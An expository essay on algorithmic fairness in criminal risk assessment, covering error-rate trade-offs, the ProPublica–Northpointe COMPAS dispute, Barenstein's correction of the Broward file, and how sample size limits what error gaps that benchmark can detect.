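# Large Criminal Justice Datasets and the Study of Algorithmic Fairness: What COMPAS and Other Small Benchmarks Cannot Show

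## Risk scores, error rates and sample size

A risk assessment tool estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested, be reconvicted or miss a court date. Hundreds of such tools exist, and American judges, prison staff and parole boards consult them when deciding whom to release and on what terms. A long dispute over whether the tools treat racial groups fairly intensified when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article for the investigative newsroom ProPublica, reported that a commercial tool called COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Computer scientists then adopted the article's data, which cover a single Florida county, as a standard test for fairness methods. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) criticises this practice. How much such a dataset can reveal depends on simple arithmetic involving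 error rates and sample size.

Developers of a risk assessment tool choose factors associated with the outcome in past records, such as age, criminal record or employment. In the usual method, as Bao and colleagues describe it, developers give each factor points according to how strongly it is associated with the outcome, then add up the points to get a score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use at the bail stage, is fairly transparent. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the project that supports the tool, the PSA uses nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges and past failures to appear in court. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for missing a hearing, another for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Tools of this kind do not use race as an input, but they usually use age. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on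 such tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white defendants, so average scores can still differ by race.

Officials use risk scores at other stages besides bail. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a US Justice Department survey of practice, covers pretrial, jail, prison, release, parole and probation. Chouldechova (2017) reports in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia allow judges to consider a score at sentencing so long as the sentence stays within the accepted guidelines. Scores are normally advisory. In the first randomised field trial of a tool, judges who saw the PSA's recommendation followed it about 70% of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. But under a 2024 Louisiana law, only prisoners whom the state's tool rates low risk can seek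 parole. ProPublica found in 2025 that no other state used scores to exclude prisoners automatically. Experts told its reporters that such a tool can predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend but cannot identify which 40.

### Four rates from one table

A risk tool estimates a probability, and officials need a cutoff to act on it. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a 35% chance of rearrest counts as high risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a normative choice, since a lower cutoff flags more future reoffenders but also more people who would not reoffend.

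The table below covers 1,000 invented people in two groups. A tool labelled each person high or low risk, and two years later researchers checked the records for recidivism, meaning a new offence within a set period. In practice, researchers look for a new arrest, charge or conviction, which is not quite the same as an offence.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 400 |
| Recorded as reoffending | 300 | 160 |
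| of these, labelled high risk | 195 | 104 |
| of these, labelled low risk | 105 | 56 |
| Not recorded as reoffending | 300 | 240 |
| of these, labelled high risk | 130 | 69 |
| of these, labelled low risk | 170 | 171 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 35% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

The base rate is the share of a group recorded as reoffending, which is 300 of 600 people in group A and 160 of 400 in group B. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people recorded as reoffending whom the tool labelled low risk, which is 35% in both groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people not recorded as reoffending whom the tool labelled high risk, which is 130 of 300 in group A and 69 of 240 in group B. An error gap is the difference between two groups in FNR or FPR. Here the FPR gap is about 14.6 percentage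 points.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who went on to reoffend. It is 60% in both groups (195 of 325 in group A and 104 of 173 in group B). An easy mistake when calculating the false positive rate is to divide the false positives by everyone labelled high risk, which gives 40% for each group and hides the gap between them.

Calibration is similar to equal PPV but stricter. It requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same recorded rate whatever their group, and it applies to every score, including low ones. The invented tool fails this test because, among people it labelled low risk, 38% reoffended in group A and 25% in group B. Conversely, Chouldechova points out that a tool with a ten-point scale can be calibrated at every score and still have unequal PPVs above the cutoff, because one group has more nines and tens.

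There are moral arguments for both calibration and equal error rates. If a score of 7 corresponds to different reoffending rates in two racial groups, a judge has a reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race, which calibration is meant to prevent. The argument for equal error rates is that, among people who would not have reoffended, the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk should not depend on race. Chouldechova measured the effect of unequal error rates using a hypothetical rule that gives people labelled high risk the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Under this rule, the average difference in sentence between the two groups' non-reoffenders is the error gap multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. If that difference is twelve months, the gap in the table means that group A's non-reoffenders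 receive sentences about 1.7 months longer on average than the other group's.

### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The four rates are not free to vary independently. Writing p for the base rate, Chouldechova gave the identity that connects them:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate follows from counting. In a group of N people, p × N reoffend, and the tool correctly labels a fraction 1 − FNR of them high risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so at a PPV of 0.60 there are two wrong labels for every three right ones. Multiplying p × N, 1 − FNR and (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who did not reoffend gives the rate.

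If PPV is 0.60 and FNR is 0.35 for both groups, the identity gives an FPR of about 43% at a base rate of 0.50 (1 × 0.667 × 0.65). At a base rate of 0.40, the first term drops to 0.667 and the FPR to about 29%. The group with more reoffenders has more correct high-risk labels and, because PPV is fixed, more wrong ones too. Those wrong labels are spread over fewer non-reoffenders, which raises the FPR. The base rates in this example are close to those in the Florida data, where Chouldechova found recorded rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

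PPV and both error rates cannot all be equal across the two groups, so Chouldechova lists three options. A designer can keep PPV equal and equalise false positive rates, but group A's false negative rate must then rise from 35% to 57%. In the Florida data, she calculates, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to reach about 70%. A designer can instead accept unequal false positive rates, as in the table. The third option is to equalise both error rates and let PPV differ, in which case 69% of people labelled high-risk in group A would reoffend, compared with 60% in group B. Chouldechova thinks the third option may be preferable in some cases, and notes that separate cutoffs for each group are one way to pursue it.

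Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores rather than labels. They set three conditions. The first is calibration in each group, meaning that 30% of people who score 0.3 reoffend. The other two are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. All three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and a tool can nearly meet them only if one of those is nearly true.

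A bigger dataset does not solve this problem. Chouldechova's identity follows from arithmetic on four counts, so it holds for a thousand people or ten million. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the designer already knows the true probability of reoffending for every combination of recorded characteristics, which is the most anyone could learn from unlimited records. Current tools are also not close to perfect prediction. One standard measure of accuracy, the area under the curve, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of people by risk. A 2021 review of six pretrial tools, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

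The result does not fix the size of the gap. If PPV in the worked example rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and everything else stays the same, the false positive rates fall to about 16% and 11%, and the gap between them shrinks from fourteen points to five. A more accurate tool can therefore be less unequal, even if it cannot be equal on every measure. Some scholars doubt that the theorem settles much about fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes Ben Green and Lily Hu, who say that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They seem right to the extent that the mathematics rules out certain combinations of numbers but leaves open the moral and political question of which number matters most at a bail hearing.

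### Who counts towards an error rate

The rates in the table describe those 1,000 people exactly, but researchers usually want to know how the tool errs on everyone it scores, including people the police have yet to arrest. For that larger population, 43% is an estimate. Another 1,000 people from the same courts might include 120 false positives in group A, or 142, because of sampling error, the chance variation in who ends up in a sample.

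An error rate can be estimated only from people for whom that error is possible. A person who reoffended cannot be a false positive, so the 460 reoffenders in the table don't help to estimate the false positive rates. Those estimates rest on the 300 people in group A and 240 in group B who did not reoffend. With so few people, a 95% confidence interval for the gap between the groups' rates (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100) runs from about 7 to 23 percentage points. The table is good evidence that a gap exists but doesn't measure its size precisely. Researchers would need about four times as many people to halve the width of the interval.

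The number of rows in a file is a bad guide to its statistical power. After filtering, Chouldechova had 6,150 Black and white defendants from Florida, but her base rates imply only about 1,800 Black and 1,500 white non-reoffenders. Each subdivision by age, sex or charge shrinks these numbers further. When she simulated sentences from the COMPAS scores, Black defendants received longer ones on average at every level of charge except the most serious felonies, where the differences were not statistically significant. The samples at that level were too small to show whether the scores were even-handed.

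Fairness research has often reported error rates as single numbers with no interval. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites surveys showing that this leads analysts to mistake random fluctuation for bias and to overlook small but real disparities in large groups. Intervals can also mislead when samples are small. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out a procedure in which an auditor certifies a model as fair if the confidence interval for the disparity includes zero. A small sample gives a wide interval, which can easily include zero, so a tool can pass because the auditor had too little data. The paper's second test flags a group when the evidence shows a disparity above a tolerance fixed in advance, but a small sample makes that evidence hard to obtain too.

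### Training a model and measuring its errors

Researchers in this field use data both to train a model and to measure its errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe training as fitting many versions of a formula to past records and keeping the one with the smallest prediction error. Because the model partly fits chance patterns in those records, it predicts them more accurately than it will predict outcomes for new people. Researchers therefore hold back some people's records as a test set and measure the model's errors on those. The size of the test set determines how precisely they can measure an error gap, however many records they used for training.

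Because COMPAS was already built, a researcher auditing its scores can use every record to measure error rates. If the researcher instead trains a new model on the same Florida data and holds back 30% for testing, any claim that the model has narrowed the gap in false positives depends on about 540 Black and 450 white non-reoffenders.

Extra data probably improves the training of a risk model and the measurement of its error rates at different speeds. Risk tools use a short list of facts such as age, criminal history and employment, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this is one reason complex machine learning methods have shown only mixed gains over older formulas. A model with so few inputs may gain little from more training data after several thousand cases, while estimates of its error rates keep improving slowly with each person added to the test set.

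Calls for larger criminal justice datasets can rest on any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The safest is that more data let researchers measure unfairness better, which follows from how sampling works as long as the added records include enough people from the smaller group. The second is that more data make models fairer. No amount of data can equalise every measure while base rates differ, so the open question is whether training on more records shrinks error gaps at all. The boldest claim is that more data make the records more accurate. Another million records collected in the same way will have the same problem if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, or if judges jail people who would have stayed out of trouble if released, since that outcome is never observed.

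## The Broward County COMPAS file

Before 2016, outsiders had little chance of checking a commercial risk tool for racial bias. Sarah Desmarais, who had helped review 19 risk assessment methods used in the United States, told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of American studies on the question. "The data do not exist," she said. ProPublica's reporters decided to collect data themselves. They chose COMPAS because it was one of the most popular tools in the country, and Broward County, Florida, because it is a large jurisdiction that uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, in a state with strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how they built the dataset, called the Broward file here.

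### From 18,610 people to 7,214

The county sheriff's office gave ProPublica scores for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Broward mainly uses COMPAS to decide whether to hold a defendant before trial, so ProPublica discarded scores from probation, parole and other stages. That left 11,757 people. Each had at least three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending, of violence and of failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

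The scores came without outcomes. To find out who had reoffended, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, running to 1 April 2016, and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. They added jail and state prison records to work out how long each person had been free. Wrongly entered names and birth dates caused some false matches, and a check of 400 random cases found an error rate of 3.75%. The reporters defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years. They left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing a hearing and charges for crimes that predated the COMPAS assessment. (Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, a separate problem that Bao and colleagues stress.)

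*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reconstructs the next cuts from ProPublica's published files. The reporters dropped the 756 people with the highest ID numbers, for no reason that Barenstein could identify. They dropped another 670 because they could not find the case or arrest behind the score, which left 10,331. They then required two years of follow-up, which left 7,214. ProPublica calculated its error rates from these 7,214 people and used 6,172 for regressions that also needed details of the defendant's case.

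| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 18,610 | People assessed in 2013 and 2014 |
| 11,757 | People assessed before trial |
| 11,001 | The same people without the 756 highest ID numbers |
| 10,331 | Those with case or arrest information |
| 7,214 | Those who pass ProPublica's two-year rule |
| 6,172 | Those who also have the case details needed for regressions |
| 5,278 | Black and white defendants among the 6,172 |

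Papers that give different sizes for "the COMPAS dataset" have often stopped at different rows of this table, so comparing their error gaps means comparing different sets of people. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses ProPublica's filters, keeps only Black and white defendants and has 5,278 people. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) starts from 11,001 and reduces them to 2,539 unique rows with eight attributes. The 60,789 observations in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) are probably scores rather than people, with at least three for each person, and only a third of them are for the risk of recidivism.

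Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from a fairness software package, gives the racial make-up of the 6,172 defendants: 3,175 African-American, 2,103 Caucasian, 509 Hispanic, 31 Asian, 11 Native American and 343 whom the sheriff's office recorded as "Other". The sheriff's categories treat Hispanic as a race. The file has enough people to compare Black and white defendants, and perhaps to make a rough comparison with Hispanic defendants. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on a sample of 1,000 people from the file. The sample included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the paper left both groups out of its results.

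### The dispute over error rates

ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. It took this cutoff from a user guide in which Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that made COMPAS, wrote that supervision agencies are interested in both medium and high scores. With this cutoff, the false positive rate was 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, and the false negative rate was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants. For violent crime scores, the false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Only a fifth of the people rated higher risk for violence went on to commit a recorded violent offence.

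Northpointe published a technical rebuttal. *Response to ProPublica*, equivant's announcement of the rebuttal, attributes the finding of racial bias to statistical errors. The company mainly argued that COMPAS has predictive parity, meaning that its positive predictive values are similar for each group. Among people labelled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

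This defence is serious because a judge can read a higher-risk label in much the same way whatever the defendant's race, which is also why calibration matters. Unequal error rates then follow from the groups' different base rates, as Chouldechova's identity shows. Northpointe called the gap "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

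Other researchers supported the company. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp) compared rearrest rates at each risk level and found rates of 29% for white and 35% for Black defendants rated low risk, 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) showed that a model using only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A tool with no information about race or criminal record can therefore produce a gap of this size.

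ProPublica replied in July 2016 that the scores look very different to a defendant. Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants had a higher-risk label, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that such a system might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" and still be biased from the defendant's. ProPublica's case is strongest where a label can lead to someone losing their freedom, because a wrongly labelled person is hardly helped by the label being about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. ProPublica also pointed out that COMPAS rated more Black defendants higher risk (59%) than reoffended (51%), but fewer white defendants higher risk (35%) than reoffended (39%).

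Northpointe objected that merging medium and high scores had inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the disparity was starker when only scores of 8 or more were counted, with rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The disparity is starker only as a ratio, which rises from about two to three. The gap between the rates falls from 21 percentage points to about 11.

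The reporters also misinterpreted their likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk label raises the odds that someone will reoffend. The ratios were 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, from which the reporters concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Their own table shows the opposite, with rates of 59% for white defendants with higher scores and 63% for Black defendants with higher scores. The label raises the odds more for white defendants, but their odds are lower to begin with.

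Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on the wrong people. Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people already under supervision after a conviction, but the reporters had kept only pretrial defendants. ProPublica replied that Broward uses the score mainly for pretrial decisions. That seems sufficient for an audit of the county's practice, but it leaves open how COMPAS performs on the people it was designed for.

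The published file of 7,214 people contained too many reoffenders, which neither side of the dispute had noticed. The two main claims are arithmetically correct for it, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches the dispute using the file's figures and concludes that both sides were right.

### The missing cutoff

Barenstein, an economist, found the problem in 2019 by plotting the number of people in the file by the date of their COMPAS assessment. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The plot should have stopped at that date, but it continued to the end of December 2014, and everyone assessed in those last nine months had reoffended.

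The cause was ProPublica's inclusion rule, which kept anyone who had spent at least two years outside jail and prison and anyone who had reoffended within two years. Suppose that COMPAS scored two defendants on 1 October 2014, eighteen months before the records end. Police arrest one of them that December, so she meets the second condition and stays in the file. The other has no new arrest, but his records cover only eighteen months, so he meets neither condition and drops out. In effect, ProPublica applied the two-year cutoff only to people without a new arrest. The Responsibly package applies the same rule when it loads the data, so its users have the same problem.

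Barenstein counted 998 reoffenders assessed after the cutoff. Removing them leaves 6,216 people and lowers the recorded two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The published file had 44% more two-year reoffenders than it should have had. As a check, he estimated the rate at 34% using a survival analysis of all 10,331 people, which can include each person for as long as the records cover them. He also tried an earlier cutoff, in mid-January 2014, to allow for time people spent in prison for the original offence, and the rate barely changed.

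The table compares the published and corrected files, using Barenstein's counts.

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Recorded as reoffending | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 57% | 35% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
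| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates are identical because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rates depend on reoffenders, so they could have changed, but they hardly did because the 998 extra people had much the same scores as the other reoffenders. Of the extra people, 62% scored 5 or more, compared with 63% of the rest. The area under the curve is almost unchanged for the same reason. Positive predictive value falls because the extra reoffenders had made the higher-risk label look more reliable than it was. Calibration results also change because the published file overstates the reoffending rate at every score from 1 to 10.

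The correction therefore weakens Northpointe's case for predictive parity more than it weakens ProPublica's main finding, which still holds. The difference in positive predictive value between the groups grows from 3.8 percentage points to 6.0. Its 95% confidence interval just includes zero in the published file but runs from about 2 to 10 points in the corrected file. Positive predictive value is higher for Black defendants, so by Northpointe's own standard the tool erred against white defendants, whose higher-risk labels were wrong more often.

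One of ProPublica's secondary points, that COMPAS underestimates reoffending by white defendants, also no longer appears to hold, since COMPAS rated 32% of them higher risk and 30% reoffended. For Black defendants, the excess of higher-risk labels over reoffenders nearly doubles.

Barenstein thought the mistake might have limited practical importance, partly because Northpointe is unlikely to have made it when building COMPAS. It probably matters more for researchers who train their own models on the file, because reoffending appears about a quarter more common in that data than it was. The fairness measures still conflict after the correction, because the groups' base rates still differ by about 13 percentage points.

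### What the file contains and what it lacks

The Broward file's one rare merit is that it links the scores a commercial tool gave to real defendants with what those defendants did next, as far as arrest records show. Anyone can use it, without the company's permission, to calculate how often COMPAS was wrong and check the answer against other people's.

The file does not show how COMPAS arrived at the scores. Researchers often describe COMPAS as a formula with 137 inputs because its questionnaire has 137 items. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant disputes this, saying that most of the items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues worked out from the company's documentation which items feed each score. The general recidivism score uses two measures of age and 26 questionnaire items. Even after adding probation records from the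 county clerk, they could compute only the four items on criminal involvement, and none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. For the violence score, they had 11 of 26 items.

Without the missing answers, nobody outside the company can recompute a score or tell whether a strange one is a mistake. Rudin and colleagues found many defendants with long criminal histories and low scores. They could not tell whether the cause was a data entry error, a calculation error or something in the missing answers.

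The gaps also weaken ProPublica's regression. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, the reporters found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. Some of that difference could come from answers about jobs and schooling, which may be related to race, rather than from race itself. Rudin and colleagues add that the regression misrepresents how COMPAS uses age. They estimated the tool's age formula and found that the score falls faster with age among younger defendants. Once they subtracted their estimate, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race. Their reconstruction rests on assumptions that only the company could verify, so it shows that the 45% figure is unreliable but does not establish the true figure.

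The file also records little about what the courts did. It does not identify judges, so researchers cannot use it to compare how different judges respond to the same score. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) notes that the file does not clearly indicate whether a defendant was detained or released before trial. It covers one county, with assessments from two years and outcomes up to early 2016, so it cannot show whether the error gaps are similar in other courts or have changed since. Barenstein was also unsure how the data treat people who leave Florida or die. A person who reoffends in another state may appear not to have reoffended.

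ProPublica calculated each defendant's age as of April 2016, which overstates how old defendants were when COMPAS scored them. Age was the strongest predictor of a higher score in ProPublica's regression.

### How the file became a benchmark

Despite this, the file became a benchmark, a standard dataset on which researchers compare methods. Fabris and colleagues surveyed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 81 used it. Only Adult, a set of 1994 US census records that researchers use to predict income, was more popular, with 118. German Credit, a set of loan records from the 1970s, came third with 35. Fabris and colleagues suggest that the fame of ProPublica's article attracted the first users, and that later researchers then had an incentive to test their methods on the same data. The file also suited the purpose because it came from a real institution, recorded race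 and had different base rates for different groups, so a fairness method had something to correct.

More recent surveys show a similar pattern. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), which covers methods for training a model across several organisations without pooling their data, found the COMPAS file in a quarter of the 48 works it reviewed. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), the file ranks third with 30 uses, behind Adult with 48 and German Credit with 37.

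Researchers still used the file regularly throughout 2026. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) includes it among three "well-established benchmarks" for comparing ways to reduce bias. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) takes it from AI Fairness 360, a software package that supplies a preprocessed version. Some uses have little to do with the original dispute. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) uses the file to test a ranking method that treats age rather than race as the protected characteristic. *tensorFM* (2026) uses it only to test how accurately a new kind of model predicts.

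*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied how people make parole decisions. To keep the biases in the COMPAS data from affecting the results, the researchers sampled defendants evenly by sex, race and outcome, then built a synthetic dataset in which every group had the same base rate. This is a reasonable design for studying human decisions, but it removes the difference in base rates that put ProPublica's measure in conflict with Northpointe's. The results therefore reveal little about how people would handle that conflict in a real court.

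Barenstein's correction has been slow to spread. He found that the recorded reoffending rate for Black and white defendants in the filtered file should be 38%, not 47%. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* reports 47.1%, and *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reports 47%, seven years after he published the correction. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) states that its five benchmark datasets, one of them from criminal justice, need no further cleaning for fairness research. Fabris and colleagues, by contrast, warn that ProPublica's processing of the Broward file is not enough, and that the lack of an agreed alternative makes it hard to reproduce results or compare methods.

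Many of these studies also ignore the COMPAS scores. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* trains its own models on age, sex, prior offences, juvenile record and type of charge, without the score. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* builds its own prediction model from a similar list, with race added. The scores are the file's main advantage over other court records. Studies that don't use them need only criminal histories and outcomes, which researchers can also get from much larger datasets.

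## What size of error gap the Broward sample can detect

Whether a researcher needs one of those larger datasets depends on the size of the error gap being studied. The Broward file has far more people than needed to establish the gap of about 21 percentage points that ProPublica reported, but too few to establish a gap of two or three points. For groups other than Black and white defendants, a gap would have to be larger still to be detected.

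The calculation begins with the standard error, which measures how far a sample's estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance. For the difference between two groups' rates, it is:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' error rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of non-reoffenders in each group when comparing false positive rates, or of reoffenders when comparing false negative rates.

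A gap is statistically significant at the conventional 5% level if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen in only one sample in 20 if there were no true gap. But a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only about half the time, because half of all estimates fall below the true value. For 80% of samples to reach significance, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable gap is about 2.8 standard errors. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) adapts this kind of guidance from clinical trials to fairness measures, including gaps in false positive rates, and notes that no earlier work seemed to have done so.

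### A gap of 21 points

ProPublica calculated its false positive rates from 1,795 Black and 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, which gives the gap between the two rates a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The gap is about 13 times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 25 points, so chance is not a credible explanation. The gap in false negative rates is about 20 points, or ten times its standard error.

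The table below gives the number of non-reoffenders needed in each group for 80% power, assuming the lower of the two false positive rates is 22%.

| True gap | Non-reoffenders needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 21 points | 75 |
| 10 points | 310 |
| 5 points | 1,200 |
| 3 points | 3,100 |
| 2 points | 6,900 |
| 1 point | 27,000 |

A sample of roughly 300 defendants would probably have been enough to detect the error gap in Broward. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many defendants.

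Barenstein's correction removes the 998 extra reoffenders, which raises the minimum detectable gap in false negative rates between Black and white defendants from 5.3 percentage points to 6.5. It does not affect the false positive calculation.

### Gaps of two or three points

Responsibly's figures imply that the slightly smaller 6,172-person version of the file has 1,514 Black and 1,281 white non-reoffenders. In those figures, the false positive rate for white defendants is 22.0%. If both groups' true rates are near 22%, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points and the minimum detectable gap is 4.4 points. A 30% test set has about 454 Black and 384 white non-reoffenders, enough to reliably detect only gaps of 8 points or more.

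Models trained on the Wisconsin dataset, 1.5 million circuit court cases published for fairness research in 2023, show error gaps of two to three percentage points. If a tool had a true gap of three points in Broward, a researcher using the whole file would find the gap statistically significant 46% of the time. With a test set of 30% of the file, the chance falls to 18%.

Small test sets can lead researchers to overestimate a real gap as well as miss it. On the 30% test set, an estimated gap has to exceed about 5.6 points to be significant. If the true gap is three points, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least about 1.9 times the true gap. If researchers publish mainly significant results from small test sets, their published estimates will exaggerate the gaps they find.

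Small samples also inflate gaps that researchers report as absolute values. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, explain that chance gaps in opposite directions cancel out when averaged, but not if their absolute values are taken first. In one of their examples, two groups of 500 and 2,000 people have identical true rates of 50%, yet the average absolute gap in samples of that size is 2 points. By the same arithmetic, a model with the same 22% false positive rate for both groups would show an average absolute gap of 2.3 points on a 30% Broward test set, about as large as the gaps in Wisconsin. Averaging across many independent samples narrows the spread of the estimates but doesn't remove the inflation.

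The choice of filter also matters when the gap is only a few points. The Black-white gap is 21.4 points in the 7,214-person version of the file and 20.3 points in the 6,172-person version. That 1.1-point difference hardly affects the argument about COMPAS, but it is more than a third of a three-point gap.

Researchers who compare two models on the same test set can detect somewhat smaller differences, because people who get the same label from both models drop out of the comparison. If a fairness method changes the labels of one non-reoffender in ten, a test set of 30% of the Broward sample can reveal a change of about six points in the gap. It is unlikely to reveal a real reduction of two or three points.

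### Hispanic and Native American defendants

*The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a law-review article on risk tools and Hispanic defendants, warns that tools developed mainly on white people may perform worse for more varied minority groups. The Broward file is poorly suited to testing this because it has only 320 Hispanic non-reoffenders. The minimum detectable error gap between Hispanic and white defendants is therefore 7.2 points in the whole file.

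The table gives minimum detectable gaps for several comparisons, again assuming false positive rates near 22%. The numbers of women are estimates that assume women reoffended at the same rate as their racial group as a whole.

| Groups compared | Non-reoffenders | Whole file | 30% test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 1,514 and 1,281 | 4.4 points | 8.0 points |
| Hispanic and white | 320 and 1,281 | 7.2 points | 13.2 points |
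| Black women and white women | about 260 and 290 | 10 points | 18 points |
| Hispanic women and white women | about 50 and 290 | 18 points | 32 points |

Violent reoffending is rarer, which makes false negative rates especially hard to compare. Carnegie Mellon University's *After-class exercise for lecture 15* (2022) tabulates COMPAS violence scores against violent rearrests, counting scores of 6 or more as high risk. Only 35 Hispanic defendants had a violent rearrest, and 28 of them scored below 6, a false negative rate of 80%. The rate for white defendants was 71%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 points lower for Hispanic defendants to 24 points higher. A gap would have to be about 21 points to be reliably detectable, as large as the one that started the COMPAS dispute.

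The file has 11 Native American defendants, and COMPAS gave eight of them a score of 5 or more. The standard error formula relies on the normal curve, which is a bad approximation for so few people. An exact interval, which uses the probability of each possible count instead, puts the true share of Native American defendants labelled higher risk between 39% and 94%. The lower end is above the white share of 33%, which is some evidence of a disparity, but the range is too wide to show whether the share is below the Black share of 58% or far above it.

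The false positive rate is even harder to estimate. Six of the 11 did not reoffend and five did, so at least three of the eight higher-risk labels went to people who did not reoffend. If exactly three of those six were labeled higher risk, the exact interval for the false positive rate is 12% to 88%; if all six were, it is 54% to 100%. Adjusting for other characteristics does not make the comparison precise either. In ProPublica's regression, the odds of a higher score were about four times as high for Native American defendants as for comparable white defendants, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 18 times.

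### Race, sex and age together

A tool may treat Black and white defendants similarly overall and still err more often on, say, young Black women. To check, researchers have to divide the file further. Its six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands make 36 groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* reports that two of these, Asian women under 25 and Native American women under 25, are empty in the Broward data. Others are nearly empty. The 6,172-person version has 82 Hispanic women, of whom perhaps 50 did not reoffend. That averages about 17 per age band, or five in a 30% test set.

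Testing many groups also produces false alarms. A researcher who tests the 34 occupied combinations at the 5% level should expect one or two significant results even if the tool is fair to everyone. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% by the number of tests, raises the minimum detectable gap in each combination from 2.8 standard errors to about 4, and the standard errors are already largest in these combinations.

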